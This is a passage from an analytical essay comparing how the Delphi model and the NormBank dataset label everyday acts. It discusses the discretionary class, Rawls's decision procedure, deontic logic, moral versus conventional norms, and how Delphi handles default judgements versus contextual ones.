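Workers were supposed to pick the value that best matched the judgement already in the rule, not give their own opinion. They were to record any doubts in the separate estimate of how many people would agree. The class label therefore shows how one worker interpreted a phrase written by another worker, or possibly by themselves.

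Jiang and colleagues describe this attribute as a three-way label of good, discretionary and bad, and don't explain how they merged the five values. The obvious way is to combine the two bad values, combine the two good values and rename the middle one. Delphi's outputs fit that reading, since it classes driving a friend to the airport as positive and mowing the lawn, though "expected", as discretionary.

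*TrustGPT* (2023), a benchmark for language models that reuses Social Chemistry, sorts the same vocabulary differently. It puts "expected" with "it's good" and keeps "it's normal" with "it's okay", so the lawn-mowing example would be classed as good. Either choice is defensible, because "expected" can mean that people ought to do something or just that they generally do.

Delphi's class labels are ordered from negative to discretionary to positive, but they don't measure how far apart two acts are. Slashing someone's tyres and dropping litter both get −1, and the heroic neighbour gets the same 1 as the driver. The five original values also had only an order. Forbes and colleagues plotted them as numbers from −2 to 2 for illustration, and admitted that strict statisticians would object.

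Like any language model, Delphi assigns a probability to each possible output. The probability reflects how strongly its training favours an answer, not how bad the act is. A model could give "it's bad" a probability near 1 for littering and a lower one for a far more serious act that people rarely discuss.

### What "discretionary" means

Jiang and colleagues define the discretionary class as neutral, for cases where the decision is up to the individual. Social Chemistry also uses the term "discretionary", but on a scale where workers rated the cultural pressure for or against an action. There it means that the culture "has little or nothing to say", as with choosing to read before bed.

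The two scales can give very different results for the same act. Forbes and colleagues use wearing clothes as an example of "Expected / OK" on the scale of social judgement, and wearing clothes in public as an example of *strong pressure for* on the scale of cultural pressure. If Jiang and colleagues merged the values in the obvious way, wearing clothes became "discretionary" in Delphi's scheme, even though nearly everybody insists on it.

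The problem extends beyond this example. When Forbes and colleagues plotted the two attributes against each other, they found good and bad acts that carried no particular pressure, and morally neutral acts that carried a lot of it. A rating in the middle of one scale therefore doesn't imply a rating in the middle of the other.

Delphi's discretionary class is wider than its definition. "It's okay" and "You don't have to" describe a free choice, but "It's expected" suggests that people would notice if someone didn't do it. "It's understandable", said of someone who skips work when ill, sounds more like an excuse than a permission. None of these answers expresses praise or condemnation, and it is safer to read a 0 that way than as a finding that the choice is entirely one's own.

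A 0 is a substantive judgement, not a sign that information is missing. Delphi's answer of "It's okay" for "drinking milk" means that there is nothing wrong with drinking milk. Delphi has no class for cases that depend on further facts. In the first version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues listed asking clarifying questions as something a machine ethics system might do, but Delphi's answer format doesn't allow for questions.

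How Forbes and colleagues gathered the data helps explain the gap. Workers could mark a situation as unclear and write no rules for it, and they could set aside a rule as confusing or vague, which they did with 2% of rules. This was a reasonable way to keep the data clean, but it meant that the workers' uncertainty was recorded as a missing judgement instead of a label that a model could learn from.

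A judgement's class does not depend on how many people agree with it. Forbes and colleagues give "It's okay to have an abortion" as an example of a claim that about half of people would agree with. The judgement in that claim is "okay", so its class would be discretionary, even if everybody agreed. In yes/no items, the stored answer is meant to reflect whether "general society" accepts the claim, but in practice it reflects whether the claim matches the rule that a worker wrote.

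### Rude, dangerous and wrong

To some extent, Delphi's phrases form a finer scale than its coarse class labels, with "rude" for small faults and "wrong" for large ones. Its output for ignoring a phone call is "rude", while its output for ignoring a call from one's boss is "wrong". "Indefensible", its output for cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag, is clearly stronger than either.

But "rude", "dangerous" and "wrong" also express different kinds of objection. "Rude" means that an act shows bad manners or disrespect for other people. "Dangerous" means that it could cause harm, as mixing bleach with ammonia could even if nobody else is in the house. "Wrong" expresses condemnation without giving a reason. An act can be rude or dangerous without being both, so there is no general answer to which of the two is worse.

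Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about marrying one's mother. They argue that "it's wrong" would be a correct answer, but so would "it's disgusting", "it's not done" and "it's illegal", which draw on emotion, custom and law respectively. All four answers are negative, but someone who wanted to know whether the marriage was legal could learn that only from the last.

Delphi can sometimes distinguish between different reasons for disapproval when the wording hardly changes. It labels throwing a ball "okay", throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude". It labels cleaning a toilet with a shirt "unsanitary" and cleaning one with a wedding dress "disgusting". These words are apt, and a scale from mild to severe could not capture the difference between them.

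At other times the word is a poor guide. Delphi calls mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour "rude", though most people would judge the theft more harshly. The training data may help explain this, because one free-form item in six comes from ETHICS, Moral Stories or Social Bias Frames, where the phrase is based on the class label instead of a worker's choice of words. For the automatic scoring, Jiang and colleagues sorted about 1,000 phrases into positive and negative, and counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right group, whichever word it used.

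Delphi's developers included judgements of both morals and manners on the basis of work in moral psychology which argues that no coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. Even readers who accept this may want to know whether an act is dangerous or merely impolite. Of Delphi's two outputs, only the phrase can show this, and it does so unreliably.

### Comparing two acts

Delphi originally had a third, relative mode that took two acts and chose the more acceptable one. The training pairs came from Scruples, a dataset Lourie and colleagues built from posts to the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Annotators had picked the less ethical act in each pair, so Jiang and colleagues reversed the labels. For example, telling people to be quiet is less acceptable than saying thank you.

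The answer is a 1 or a 2, depending on whether the first or second act is judged more acceptable. It comes with no phrase and can't be a tie, so the chosen act may still be bad, or both acts may be harmless. Some of the published comparisons are subtle. Delphi rates stabbing someone *with* a cheeseburger as more acceptable than stabbing someone *over* a cheeseburger. Others are mistaken, such as the preference for eating meat a week past its date over meat three days past it.

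In the first version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues reported results for this mode alongside the other two. The revision, *Can machines learn morality?*, moved them to an appendix because Delphi wasn't intended for comparing acts, and the main results in the 2025 article also leave them out. The 1.7 million still include the pairs, which make up less than 2% of the total.

Dropping the relative mode made Delphi's judgements less finely graded, because only that mode directly compared two negative acts to determine which was worse. When the free-form answer for both acts is "wrong", it doesn't show which is worse.

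### The case from Rawls

Jiang and colleagues justify learning from examples by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls. In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), Rawls imagined presenting a range of moral cases to a range of people and studying their judgements. Patterns that many people shared would leave out personal quirks and biases. A theorist could then state the patterns as general principles, which Rawls called explications, and apply them to new cases.

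Rawls never carried out the procedure, which would have been impractical in 1951. About fifty years later, cognitive scientists tried small versions of it in the laboratory. Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as a much larger version, with crowdworkers to supply the judgements and machine learning to find the patterns.

Jiang and colleagues give two main reasons for starting from judgements instead of principles. First, machines are bad at applying abstract rules when the rules conflict. Lying to protect a loved one's feelings, for example, breaks the rule "it's wrong to lie" in order to follow the rule "it's wrong to hurt your loved ones", and nothing in either rule determines which takes priority. Second, somebody has to choose the principles, and they didn't think researchers should impose their own. They admit that their method only reduces this problem, since they still had to choose the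 datasets.

The method also does not require a position on whether moral truths exist. If they do, refining common moral opinion might lead towards them, much as science grew out of ordinary observation. If morality is a human construction, the method still describes what people believe. This is a fair argument for collecting judgements, though it assumes a broader and more careful collection than the Commonsense Norm Bank.

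Delphi is less like Rawls's method than it may seem. Rawls wanted the theorist to produce principles that other people could read and dispute, whereas Delphi applies its patterns to new cases without stating them, because they exist only as the values of 11 billion parameters. In the first version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues based their case on descriptive ethics, the study of what people in fact judge right or wrong. They set out the debt to Rawls in the revision, after Regina Rini had joined the project. The Commonsense Norm Bank had the same number of items in both versions, which suggests that they used Rawls more to defend the method than to design it.

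Rawls later came to think that collecting judgements wasn't enough. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that we have to "work from both ends" in ethics. We should sometimes revise a principle to fit a firm moral judgement, and sometimes reject a widely held judgement because it conflicts with justice. Philosophers call this mutual correction reflective equilibrium. It addresses the worry that the 1951 procedure would pick up a widely shared prejudice along with the other patterns in people's judgements.

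Jiang and colleagues accept the point and say that Delphi doesn't complete both ends. They explored corrections in two later systems, Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid. The closest thing to a correcting principle in the original Delphi is their decision to include Social Bias Frames to counter racism and sexism. Social Bias Frames accounts for 28,242 of the 1,670,620 items, which serve as more examples to imitate and do not override the others.

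## Can one set of labels be translated into the other?

NormBank and Delphi each sort behaviour into three ordered classes, which can be paired by order: expected with positive, okay with discretionary, and unexpected with negative. The labels are coded 2, 1 and 0 in the released NormBank data and 1, 0 and −1 in Delphi, so subtracting one from NormBank's codes gives Delphi's. A programmer could add all of NormBank to Delphi's training data this way with a line of code.

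Matching the two sets of labels by rank would give the wrong result for many acts, because NormBank's highest label is for what is required or very likely, while Delphi's is for what is good.

### Nine combinations

The grid below gives an everyday act for each combination of a norm label and a class label. "Real norm label" means that a NormBank worker gave the act its norm label and the class label is a guess. "Real Delphi judgement" means that the class label comes from Delphi and the norm label is a guess. "Constructed" means that both labels are guesses.

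| | Positive | Discretionary | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A nurse comforts a frightened child in hospital (constructed) | A darkroom technician hangs film to dry (real norm label) | Football fans shout abuse at the referee (constructed) |
| **Okay** | Driving a friend to the airport (real Delphi judgement) | Listening to music on headphones in an arcade (real norm label) | Ignoring a friend's phone call (real Delphi judgement) |
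| **Unexpected** | A shopper pays for a stranger's groceries (constructed) | Growing tomatoes outdoors in freezing weather (real norm label) | A British civil servant accepts gifts from lobbyists (real norm label) |

Only the nurse, music and civil servant examples fit the proposed mapping. The shopper and football fan examples count most against it, because the mapping reverses good and bad in them.

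Shoppers rarely pay for a stranger's groceries, so the act counts as unexpected under the probability half of NormBank's definition. Subtracting one would then give it Delphi's code for a bad act. The same would happen to most heroism, which people admire partly because it is rare. Another worker might label the shopper's generosity "okay" because it is permitted, which the definitions also allow. The mapping would then give 0, which is closer but still doesn't record that the act is praiseworthy.

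Abuse of a referee is the opposite case. It is predictable at football matches, so "expected" is a fair label for a fan in a stadium, and the mapping would turn it into a good act. A worker who thought of the abuse as stigmatised would choose "unexpected", and the mapping would happen to give the right answer. As with speeding, the definitions don't settle which worker is right. A translation that depends on which half of a definition a worker had in mind isn't much use, particularly as NormBank doesn't record this.

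Translating in the other direction is no easier. The examples of the nurse, the drive to the airport and the stranger's groceries are all positive, but each has a different norm label. We can't infer from an act being good whether people require it, allow it or would be surprised by it.

Delphi's vocabulary is also evidence against the mapping. In the examples Jiang and colleagues published, "It's expected" is the judgement on both mowing the lawn during the daytime and mixing bleach with ammonia to produce chloramine in a laboratory, neither of which is especially virtuous. Social Chemistry 101 used "Expected / OK" as a single value, so the workers whose judgements Delphi learned to predict had one category for NormBank's top two labels.

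A coarser translation fixes some of the mismatches. For one of their accuracy scores, Jiang and colleagues merged the positive and discretionary classes because the boundary between them is often unclear. If we also merge "expected" with "okay", each side has two classes, and the darkroom technician and the drive to the airport now fit. This brings the total to five matching cells out of nine. The four that still fail include the two worst errors, the shopper and the football fans.

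The grid doesn't show how often the mapping would fail in practice, because it gives each combination one cell, however common that combination is. Most everyday acts may well fall in cells where the mapping works. To find out, researchers would need to have the same people label one set of acts under both schemes, with the circumstances written out. A high rate of agreement would make the norm label a useful clue to the class label, but the two would still mean different things, and the exceptions would include some of the best and worst behaviour in the data.

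### Obligatory, optional and forbidden

Deontic logic sorts acts into three classes, obligatory, forbidden and optional, and comparing these with the other two schemes helps to explain the failures. O(A) means "A is obligatory". An act is forbidden if its omission is obligatory (O(¬A)), and optional if neither the act nor its omission is obligatory (¬O(A) ∧ ¬O(¬A)). Every act belongs to exactly one class, provided that no act is both obligatory and forbidden.

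Under these definitions, replacing an act with its omission swaps "obligatory" and "forbidden" and leaves "optional" unchanged. If stopping at a red light is obligatory, then not stopping is forbidden, and if whistling is optional, then not whistling is optional too.

Each half of NormBank's definitions obeys this rule if we apply it consistently. The duty half is already close to the deontic classes, especially because "okay" excludes anything required. The probability half obeys the rule because the probability of not doing something is one minus the probability of doing it. If 95% of people do something, 5% don't, and a moderate probability stays moderate.

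Because the definition joins its two halves with "or", a behaviour can count as expected just by being overwhelmingly likely. Not paying for a stranger's groceries is expected in this sense, and paying for them is unexpected, but in deontic logic both are optional. Users can't easily look for such cases in the data, because Ziems and colleagues removed negations from the behaviours before workers saw them.

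Delphi's class labels break the rule for a different reason. They evaluate acts and don't impose duties. Driving a friend to the airport is positive, but letting the friend take the train isn't negative. Philosophers call good acts that go beyond duty supererogatory. The three deontic classes group such acts with whistling as optional, so Delphi's scheme is more informative here.

Delphi's class label is less informative about duties. Most employers would regard showing up to work on time as an obligation, but it is probably discretionary in Delphi's scheme. Delphi can still express a duty in its open-text judgement, for example with "you should", but a program that keeps only the class label will lose it.

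| Deontic class | Nearest norm label | Nearest class label |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Expected, when the reason is duty and not likelihood | None; a duty may be positive or discretionary |
| Optional | Okay, although rare optional acts may be unexpected | Discretionary, or positive if the act is good |
| Forbidden | Unexpected, when the reason is a prohibition and not rarity | Negative, which also covers acts that are merely unkind or unwise |

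The schemes also treat circumstances differently. Suppose we write a conditional duty as C → O(A), using the ordinary "if" of classical logic. If C stands for being a doctor and A for keeping a patient's secret, the formula means that doctors must keep patients' secrets. It then follows that (C ∧ D) → O(A) for any further condition D, so a doctor must keep the secret even if the patient is about to kill someone, where most people would want an exception.

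Some deontic logicians write O(A | C) for "A is obligatory given C", with rules that allow a further condition D to cancel the duty. A NormBank entry resembles this notation, since its label applies to one set of constraints and may change when another constraint is added. Delphi can also change its answer when a condition is added to the text, but it has no stated rule for when it should.

### Do moral and conventional norms differ in kind?

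Both schemes can put cruelty and bad manners under a single label. Whether that matters depends partly on whether moral rules and social conventions are distinct, which psychologists and philosophers have long disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces the modern debate to Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist who argued from the 1970s onwards that even young children separate the two. "Moral" here means the opposite of "non-moral", not of "immoral". Turiel was studying what kind of judgement a child makes, whether or not it is correct.

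In these experiments, Turiel and others described a transgression to a child and asked whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if a teacher or principal allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. Children typically said that hitting someone would be wrong whatever the teacher said and wherever it happened, and gave the harm to the victim as the reason. They said that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Most children made this distinction by their fourth birthday.

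If moral and conventional judgements form two natural kinds, these answers should go together for adults and for serious wrongs as well. Most of the early studies used only what Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) called "schoolyard" transgressions. Their own study included whipping, slavery and rape, and the answers differed greatly from Turiel's pattern. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) later found that people judged harmful acts less severely if the acts had happened long ago or far away. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat moral wrongs as wrong everywhere and always.

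A second problem is that some apparent breaches of etiquette get the "moral" answers. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked American students about a dinner guest who spits in a glass of water before drinking it. They tended to think this was wrong even if the hosts allowed it, and Nichols attributed their answers to disgust. Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009) repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting had affected anyone badly. Since 71% said it had, harm may explain the answers after all.

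But harm doesn't seem to explain everything. Berniūnas and colleagues asked about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they considered harmless.

Victor Kumar defends the moral-conventional distinction by arguing that the features of a natural kind need only cluster together, so a few exceptions don't refute it. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) suggest that some exceptions come from poor reasoning about imaginary cases. In their study, people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture that had agreed to allow it. Critics have also challenged the methods of Kelly, Stich and colleagues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the natural-kind claim as an open question. Sackris writes in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional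 Distinction* that recent work has led many to conclude that moral judgement is not a distinctive kind.

Jiang and colleagues justify including etiquette by siding with the sceptics, who doubt that rudeness is a separate kind of wrong. They are more confident about this than the evidence justifies, but including etiquette doesn't depend on it. People often call things rude, so a model meant to predict everyday judgements has to cover rudeness either way.

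The dispute matters more for the labels because, if Turiel was right, Delphi's negative class mixes acts that an authority could make acceptable with acts that no authority could. For example, a teacher can allow pupils to wear pyjamas to school but can't make it acceptable for them to hit a classmate.

NormBank's labels don't separate moral norms from conventions either, though its constraints sometimes contain the relevant information. In one entry, smoking a cigar in a limousine is okay under several conditions, one of which is that the limousine's rules don't forbid it. This is close to Turiel's question about whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. The constraint for country could likewise help answer his question about whether the act would be wrong in other places.

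A researcher could search NormBank for behaviours whose label changes with a rule or a country, and treat those as possible conventions. The remaining behaviours would be harder to interpret because workers chose their own constraints, so a rule may be missing from an entry only because nobody thought of it.

### Judgements that aren't moral at all

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, that many of the judgements in Delphi's data have nothing to do with morality or manners. They note that Delphi judges drinking soy milk with a soy allergy to be "bad", though this may be unhealthy but is hard to see as unethical. They also cite its answer to drinking coffee if you're Mormon, "you shouldn't", which presumably reflects a religious rule. In their view, calling all of this "descriptive morality" confuses medical advice and religious rules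 with moral judgement.

They trace part of the problem to words like "should". The answer to "should I do my homework?" may depend on what I want, what I am trying to achieve or what the rules demand. Only the last could make it an ethical question. The wording doesn't indicate which one is meant, but Delphi still has to answer.

The objection is persuasive against calling the judgements "moral", but less so against collecting them. Some ethical traditions recognise duties to oneself, but an allergic person drinking soy milk is a weak example of breaching one. Serving soy milk to an allergic guest is more clearly a moral issue, and a model can't judge it properly without knowing that allergies are dangerous. Such a system therefore needs medical facts somewhere. The mistake is to put the host and the careless drinker in the same negative class and let users assume that both acted immorally.

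NormBank seems to escape the objection, because Ziems and colleagues meant its labels to describe regularities. Someone can call growing tomatoes in freezing weather unexpected without thinking it immoral, simply because the crop is likely to fail.

NormBank's "expected" label still has the mixture that Talat and colleagues criticise, because it covers both what people ought to do and what they will probably do. "Should" is ambiguous in much the same way. When we say we expect rain, we are only predicting it, but when we say we expect employees to turn up on time, we can also mean that they have a duty to.

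The objection therefore applies to NormBank when someone uses its labels as moral verdicts, and the name "taboo" in the released data encourages that use. If a developer trained a moral model using the simple mapping, the model would classify both the gardener and the civil servant as wrongdoers.

### Does training on NormBank help with moral judgement?

One experiment connects the two kinds of label. Ziems and colleagues took the RoBERTa classifier they had trained to predict norm labels and trained it further on other tasks, to see whether it would do better than a RoBERTa model without the NormBank training. Two of the tasks are explicitly moral and come from SCRUPLES, the collection that Jiang and colleagues used for Delphi's comparisons of acts. In Anecdotes, the model gives a moral classification of a situation, and in Dilemmas it chooses the less ethical of two acts.

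They also tried two other datasets as the first stage of training. Social IQa has questions about people's motives and emotional reactions, and CosmosQA has questions about cause and effect in everyday situations. Neither was built to teach norms, so they help show whether an improvement comes from norms or from extra training on descriptions of everyday life. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each final task, averaged over five runs.

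| First stage | Anecdotes | Dilemmas | Social IQa | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 64.3 | 59.9 | 59.8 |
| CosmosQA | 68.3 | 67.4 | 64.1 | – |
| Social IQa | 68.0 | 70.9 | – | 63.5 |
| NormBank | 68.7 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 61.2 |

Training first on NormBank raised accuracy on Dilemmas by 6.8 percentage points, but training first on Social IQa, which has no norm labels, raised it by 6.6 points. Ziems and colleagues don't mark the 0.2-point difference as statistically significant. Most of the improvement could come from training on social situations of any kind, so the NormBank result is not strong evidence that learning expectations helps with ethics.

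The result on Anecdotes is more specific to NormBank but much smaller. The gain is 0.4 points, or four more correct answers in every thousand. It is statistically significant compared with the plain model and the one that started with Social IQa, but not the one that started with CosmosQA. On the two tasks that aren't about morality, NormBank did about as well as CosmosQA on one and worse than Social IQa on the other. Ziems and colleagues conclude that NormBank is useful for a range of tasks, which seems fair, but the figures don't show that it is especially useful for moral ones.

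Even a large gain wouldn't have supported the mapping from "expected" to "positive". After the first stage, the model trained for seven passes on the new task, using that task's own answers. It could learn from those answers that an unexpected act may be generous or an expected one cruel, so it didn't have to treat the old labels as moral verdicts.

A stricter test would repeat the experiment with NormBank's labels shuffled at random among the same entries. If accuracy on Dilemmas still rose by nearly seven points, the gain would be due to the descriptions of people and places. If the gain disappeared, the labels would have contributed to it, and it would be worth finding out which of their two meanings was responsible.

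## What can each say about an act described without context?

If someone enters only "yelling", Delphi returns a judgement, as it does for almost any text, but NormBank has no entry to look up. Delphi's answer to such a bare description is a default judgement for the usual case, and it may change once someone adds the place, the people or the reasons.

Delphi can't indicate that a description gives too little information, since even "discretionary" is a verdict. A user who enters one word therefore gets the same kind of answer as a user who describes the whole scene, with nothing to mark the answer to the one-word entry as provisional.

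### Mowing the lawn

Jiang and colleagues published several series in which they varied the details of a short description. The series about mowing the lawn has eleven versions.

| Description | Open-text judgement |
|---|---|
| Mowing the lawn | It's expected |
| ... using a mower | It's expected |
| ... during the daytime | It's expected |
| ... using a broken mower | It's bad |
| ... using a broken mower that got fixed | It's okay |
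| ... using a mower you stole from your neighbour | It's rude |
| ... when there's no grass | You shouldn't |
| ... late at night | It's rude |
| ... late at night if you live in the middle of nowhere | It's okay |
| ... late at night if your neighbours cannot hear the noise | It's ok |
| ... late at night when your neighbours are in town | It's rude |

Adding a mower or daylight to "mowing the lawn" doesn't change Delphi's answer, presumably because most people who mow a lawn use a mower and do it by day, so anyone who hears the phrase already assumes both. Delphi can give the same answer without representing the scene, because its training made "It's expected" the most likely phrase for the description, with or without these details.

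Mowing late at night is rude, but it becomes okay again if the house is in the middle of nowhere. With M for mowing, N for late at night and R for a remote house, the judgements are:

- M: expected
- M ∧ N: rude
- M ∧ N ∧ R: okay

The late hour overrides the default that mowing is fine, and the remote house then overrides the objection to the late hour. In classical logic, a rule that mowing is always fine would settle all three cases. The objection was probably to the noise, since having neighbours who can't hear it has the same effect as having none. Delphi doesn't output reasons, so we can only infer this from the pattern of its judgements.

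The default for ignoring a phone call is less secure. Delphi's answer is "It's rude", and it stays "rude" if the call is urgent or comes from a friend or your parents. But the answer changes to okay if you are on a bus, if you hate the caller, or if the callers are parents who abandoned you. Whether "rude" is a sensible default depends on which calls a person mostly gets. For someone who gets mainly sales calls, "okay" would be a better default.

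Delphi can also keep its default judgement when the user supplies a circumstance that should change it. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi calls eating with your left hand "normal" even when the description places the meal in India or Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive.

### What happened to "always" and "never"

Every row of NormBank's released data names one of the 129 settings and has an entry in the constraints field. The shortest of these entries is 14 characters long, enough for one brief condition. NormBank therefore gives no verdict on an act such as yelling without a setting and at least one other condition.

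The workers' form allowed norms without constraints. If a behaviour was always expected in a setting, whoever was involved, the worker could leave the table of constraints blank and tick a box for "always expected". Other boxes covered "never expected", "always okay" and "never okay". A tick for "always okay" would have been stronger than a default, because it leaves no room for exceptions, but it would still have applied to only one setting.

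The "always" and "never" ticks don't seem to have reached the released data. No column records them, and there are no rows without constraints, which a blank table would have produced. Ziems and colleagues don't explain what they did with these answers. There may have been few of them, because the form offered a bonus of $0.18 for each additional constraint, and a worker who ticked a box and left the table blank couldn't earn it.

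NormBank comes closest to a default judgement in rows whose constraints only exclude people. In a darkroom, discussing the merits of collectivism and individualism is okay for anyone who isn't an infant, a toddler, a preschooler or a gradeschooler. Exceeding the speed limit in a car is unexpected for anyone who isn't an officer. Nobody checked that these exceptions were complete, although both rows read like general rules. The speeding row, for example, also applies the label "unexpected" to a driver rushing an injured child to hospital, because that driver isn't an officer.

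Every norm in NormBank has at least one constraint, but one column of the data could make it look as if some have none. The release splits each set of constraints into those "given" and one to predict, presumably to help people train models that guess a missing constraint. If a norm has only one constraint, the "given" column contains just the connecting word AND. A program that read only that column and the label would classify talking about sex in a cafe as taboo, with no sign that the worker had a barista in mind.

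### Why counting labels doesn't help

The most common label among NormBank's rows for a behaviour can't be used as its default label, because the form asked workers to fill in all three categories. If every worker had written one set of constraints for each label, every behaviour would have equal numbers of expected, okay and unexpected rows, whether it was reading in a library or setting fire to the shelves. The real counts are uneven, but they reflect the workers' inventiveness and the bonus for adding detail.

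The logic of the form also distorts the counts. In the qualifying test's example of eating shrimp in a restaurant, the correct answers fill four tables for "unexpected" and one for "okay". Each table becomes a row in the released data, so a majority vote would label eating shrimp taboo, even though the single "okay" row covers most American diners.

### What a verdict on a bare act requires

Let v(a, c) be the verdict on an act a in a context c, where c includes all the relevant circumstances that a bare description omits. NormBank supplies some of these verdicts, with c only partly filled in. A default judgement is a verdict on a alone. To get from v(a, c) to a default, we need one of two things:

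- the probability of each context, P(c | a), and a way of combining the verdicts, or
- a rule for choosing which context to judge, such as "judge the most typical case".

NormBank supplies neither. P(c | a) is the probability of the context *given that someone performs the act*, which can differ greatly from how common the context is overall. For example, most people spend little time on roller coasters, but a fair amount of yelling happens there.

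Suppose that yelling happens in only three contexts. The probabilities and verdicts below are invented, and the verdicts use Delphi's codes for positive, discretionary and negative.

| Context | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cheering at a match | 0.40 | 1 |
| Calling to someone across a building site | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shouting at a colleague in anger | 0.35 | −1 |

The same table puts yelling in a different class depending on which of three rules we use. If we judge yelling by its most likely context, cheering, it is positive. If we take the average, the result is (0.40 × 1) + (0.25 × 0) + (0.35 × −1) = 0.05, which is close enough to zero to call discretionary. If we judge it by the worst case, it is negative.

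The most-typical rule's verdict depends on how finely we divide the contexts. If we split cheering into football (0.22) and basketball (0.18), shouting in anger becomes the most likely single context at 0.35, and the verdict changes from positive to negative even though nothing about yelling has changed. Adding up the probabilities of all contexts that share a verdict avoids this and puts positive ahead again with 0.40, but that verdict would still be wrong 60% of the time.

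Averaging requires a measure of how good or bad each case is, but the class labels only put acts in order. If an angry outburst counts three times as heavily as a cheer, the average falls to 0.40 − 1.05 = −0.65, and yelling becomes negative.

The worst-case rule avoids both difficulties, but it classifies nearly every act as wrong. Handing someone a glass of water would count as wrong because the water could be poisoned. To make the rule usable, we would have to ignore sufficiently improbable contexts, which would again require knowing how probable each context is.

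Delphi doesn't apply any of these rules explicitly. Its defaults come from general statements that crowdworkers wrote, probably with ordinary cases in mind. But they wrote most of those statements in response to confessions, requests for judgement or letters to advice columns. People seldom write to an advice column about yelling that bothered nobody, so Delphi's defaults could lean towards disapproval.

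### The waiter's soda

The norms for the separate conditions of a context do not determine the verdict for the full context. In the waiter example from Ziems and colleagues, drinking soda is okay for waiters and okay at work, but not for waiters at work.

Some invented numbers show why the three judgements are consistent. Of 100 occasions when a waiter drinks soda, 90 might be at home or on a break and 10 while serving customers. Of 100 occasions when somebody drinks soda while working, 97 might involve people in other jobs, such as office staff and lorry drivers, and 3 might involve waiters. The typical case in each group is fine. A waiter who drinks soda while serving is in the minority in both, so neither general judgement was about that case.

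A norm with a single condition is still a default, because it leaves out all the other conditions. One NormBank row labels drinking beer in an arena as unexpected for a player. The worker presumably imagined a player during a match, but the row also fits a player whose team has just won the championship, when drinking beer would not be unusual. Another row, about a server eating a pastry in a cafe, adds that the server is busy, hungry and working, which leaves less to guess. NormBank's two or three constraints per norm reduce the problem of missing context but can't remove it.

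Systems for defeasible reasoning often let a more specific norm override a general one. This gives the right answer for the waiter if someone has recorded a norm for waiters who are working. If the system has only the two single-condition norms, both verdicts are "okay" and no more specific norm overrides them. Nobody could record every combination, since twenty yes-or-no conditions have 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, and SCENE lists hundreds of constraints. A classifier trained on NormBank can guess the verdict for unrecorded combinations, but it has to learn from examples when two individually harmless conditions are bad together.

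### Is Delphi wrong about yelling?

Ziems and colleagues give three examples of behaviour they say Delphi treats as inappropriate: yelling and clenching your fists, breathing heavily, and asking someone personal questions about their sex life. NormBank lists each as acceptable in a particular context. Guests can yell on a roller coaster, athletes can breathe heavily on a running track, and doctors can ask intimate questions at a routine check-up.

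These exceptions don't show that the defaults are wrong. "Birds fly" is a good default even though penguins don't. Similarly, it can be true both that people generally shouldn't ask others about their sex lives and that doctors may. It would be a fault in Delphi if it still gave a bad answer when the context was included, as in "yelling on a roller coaster", but Ziems and colleagues report only its judgements without the context. They concede that many of these judgements seem reasonable if we imagine a conventional story behind the description.

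Delphi's default for intimate questions suits the usual case, since most people would find them intrusive from anyone but a doctor, a partner or a close friend. Its default for yelling is defensible too, because the clenched fists suggest anger. Its default for heavy breathing looks like a mistake, since people mostly breathe heavily because they have been exerting themselves or are ill, and neither is inappropriate. Perhaps the behaviour appears in Delphi's training data mainly when it annoyed somebody.

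Ziems and colleagues make a stronger case when they object to forced choices, because Delphi's format doesn't allow it to state exceptions to a judgement. A person might say that yelling is rude "unless you're on a roller coaster", and the listener would learn that the judgement had limits.

### The test on 259 situations

The best evidence that Delphi can revise a default judgement comes from a test by Jiang and colleagues. They wrote 259 moral situations with contexts of varying complexity and checked whether adding context to a simple scenario moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's. It did in 100% of cases. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match. Delphi's accuracy on these situations was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's.

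With three classes, Delphi's judgement can change in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Suppose people judge an act negative, but discretionary once they know the reason for it. If Delphi's judgement moves from negative to positive, the change is too large. Errors in the size of the change affected about a quarter of the results, and they matter because excusing someone for an act is different from praising them for it.

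A perfect score for direction is hard to reconcile with the claim that models like Delphi lack any capacity for defeasible reasoning. But the researchers wrote the situations themselves, and the sample was small. Even 259 correct answers in 259 independent comparisons would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The left-handed meal in India is an error of direction, so such errors do occur.

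The test also measures only how Delphi responds to context it is given. A model with terrible default judgements could do well if added context always shifted them in the right direction. The test also did not require Delphi to detect that a fact was missing.

### Asking for the missing fact

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that gives Delphi's initial judgement and then asks the user a question. In the paper's main example, offering someone a cup of coffee is nice by default, courteous if the person is a colleague and irresponsible if the person is a toddler. Asking who was offered the coffee is therefore useful, while asking when it was offered probably isn't.

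To collect examples of questions, the team asked crowdworkers to imagine that a colleague wanted advice about a situation. Five workers wrote a question for each of 6,425 situations. They rarely asked the same thing, and exact duplicates occurred in only 10% of situations. For "tipping people decently", one worker wanted to know whether the service was good and another whether the person could afford to tip. A model trained only to imitate these questions would have no way of telling which answers mattered most, so Pyatkin and colleagues added a second stage of training:

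1. The model writes a question about a situation.
2. Another model invents two answers, one that strengthens the default judgement and one that weakens it.
3. A third model combines each answer with the original situation to make a new description.
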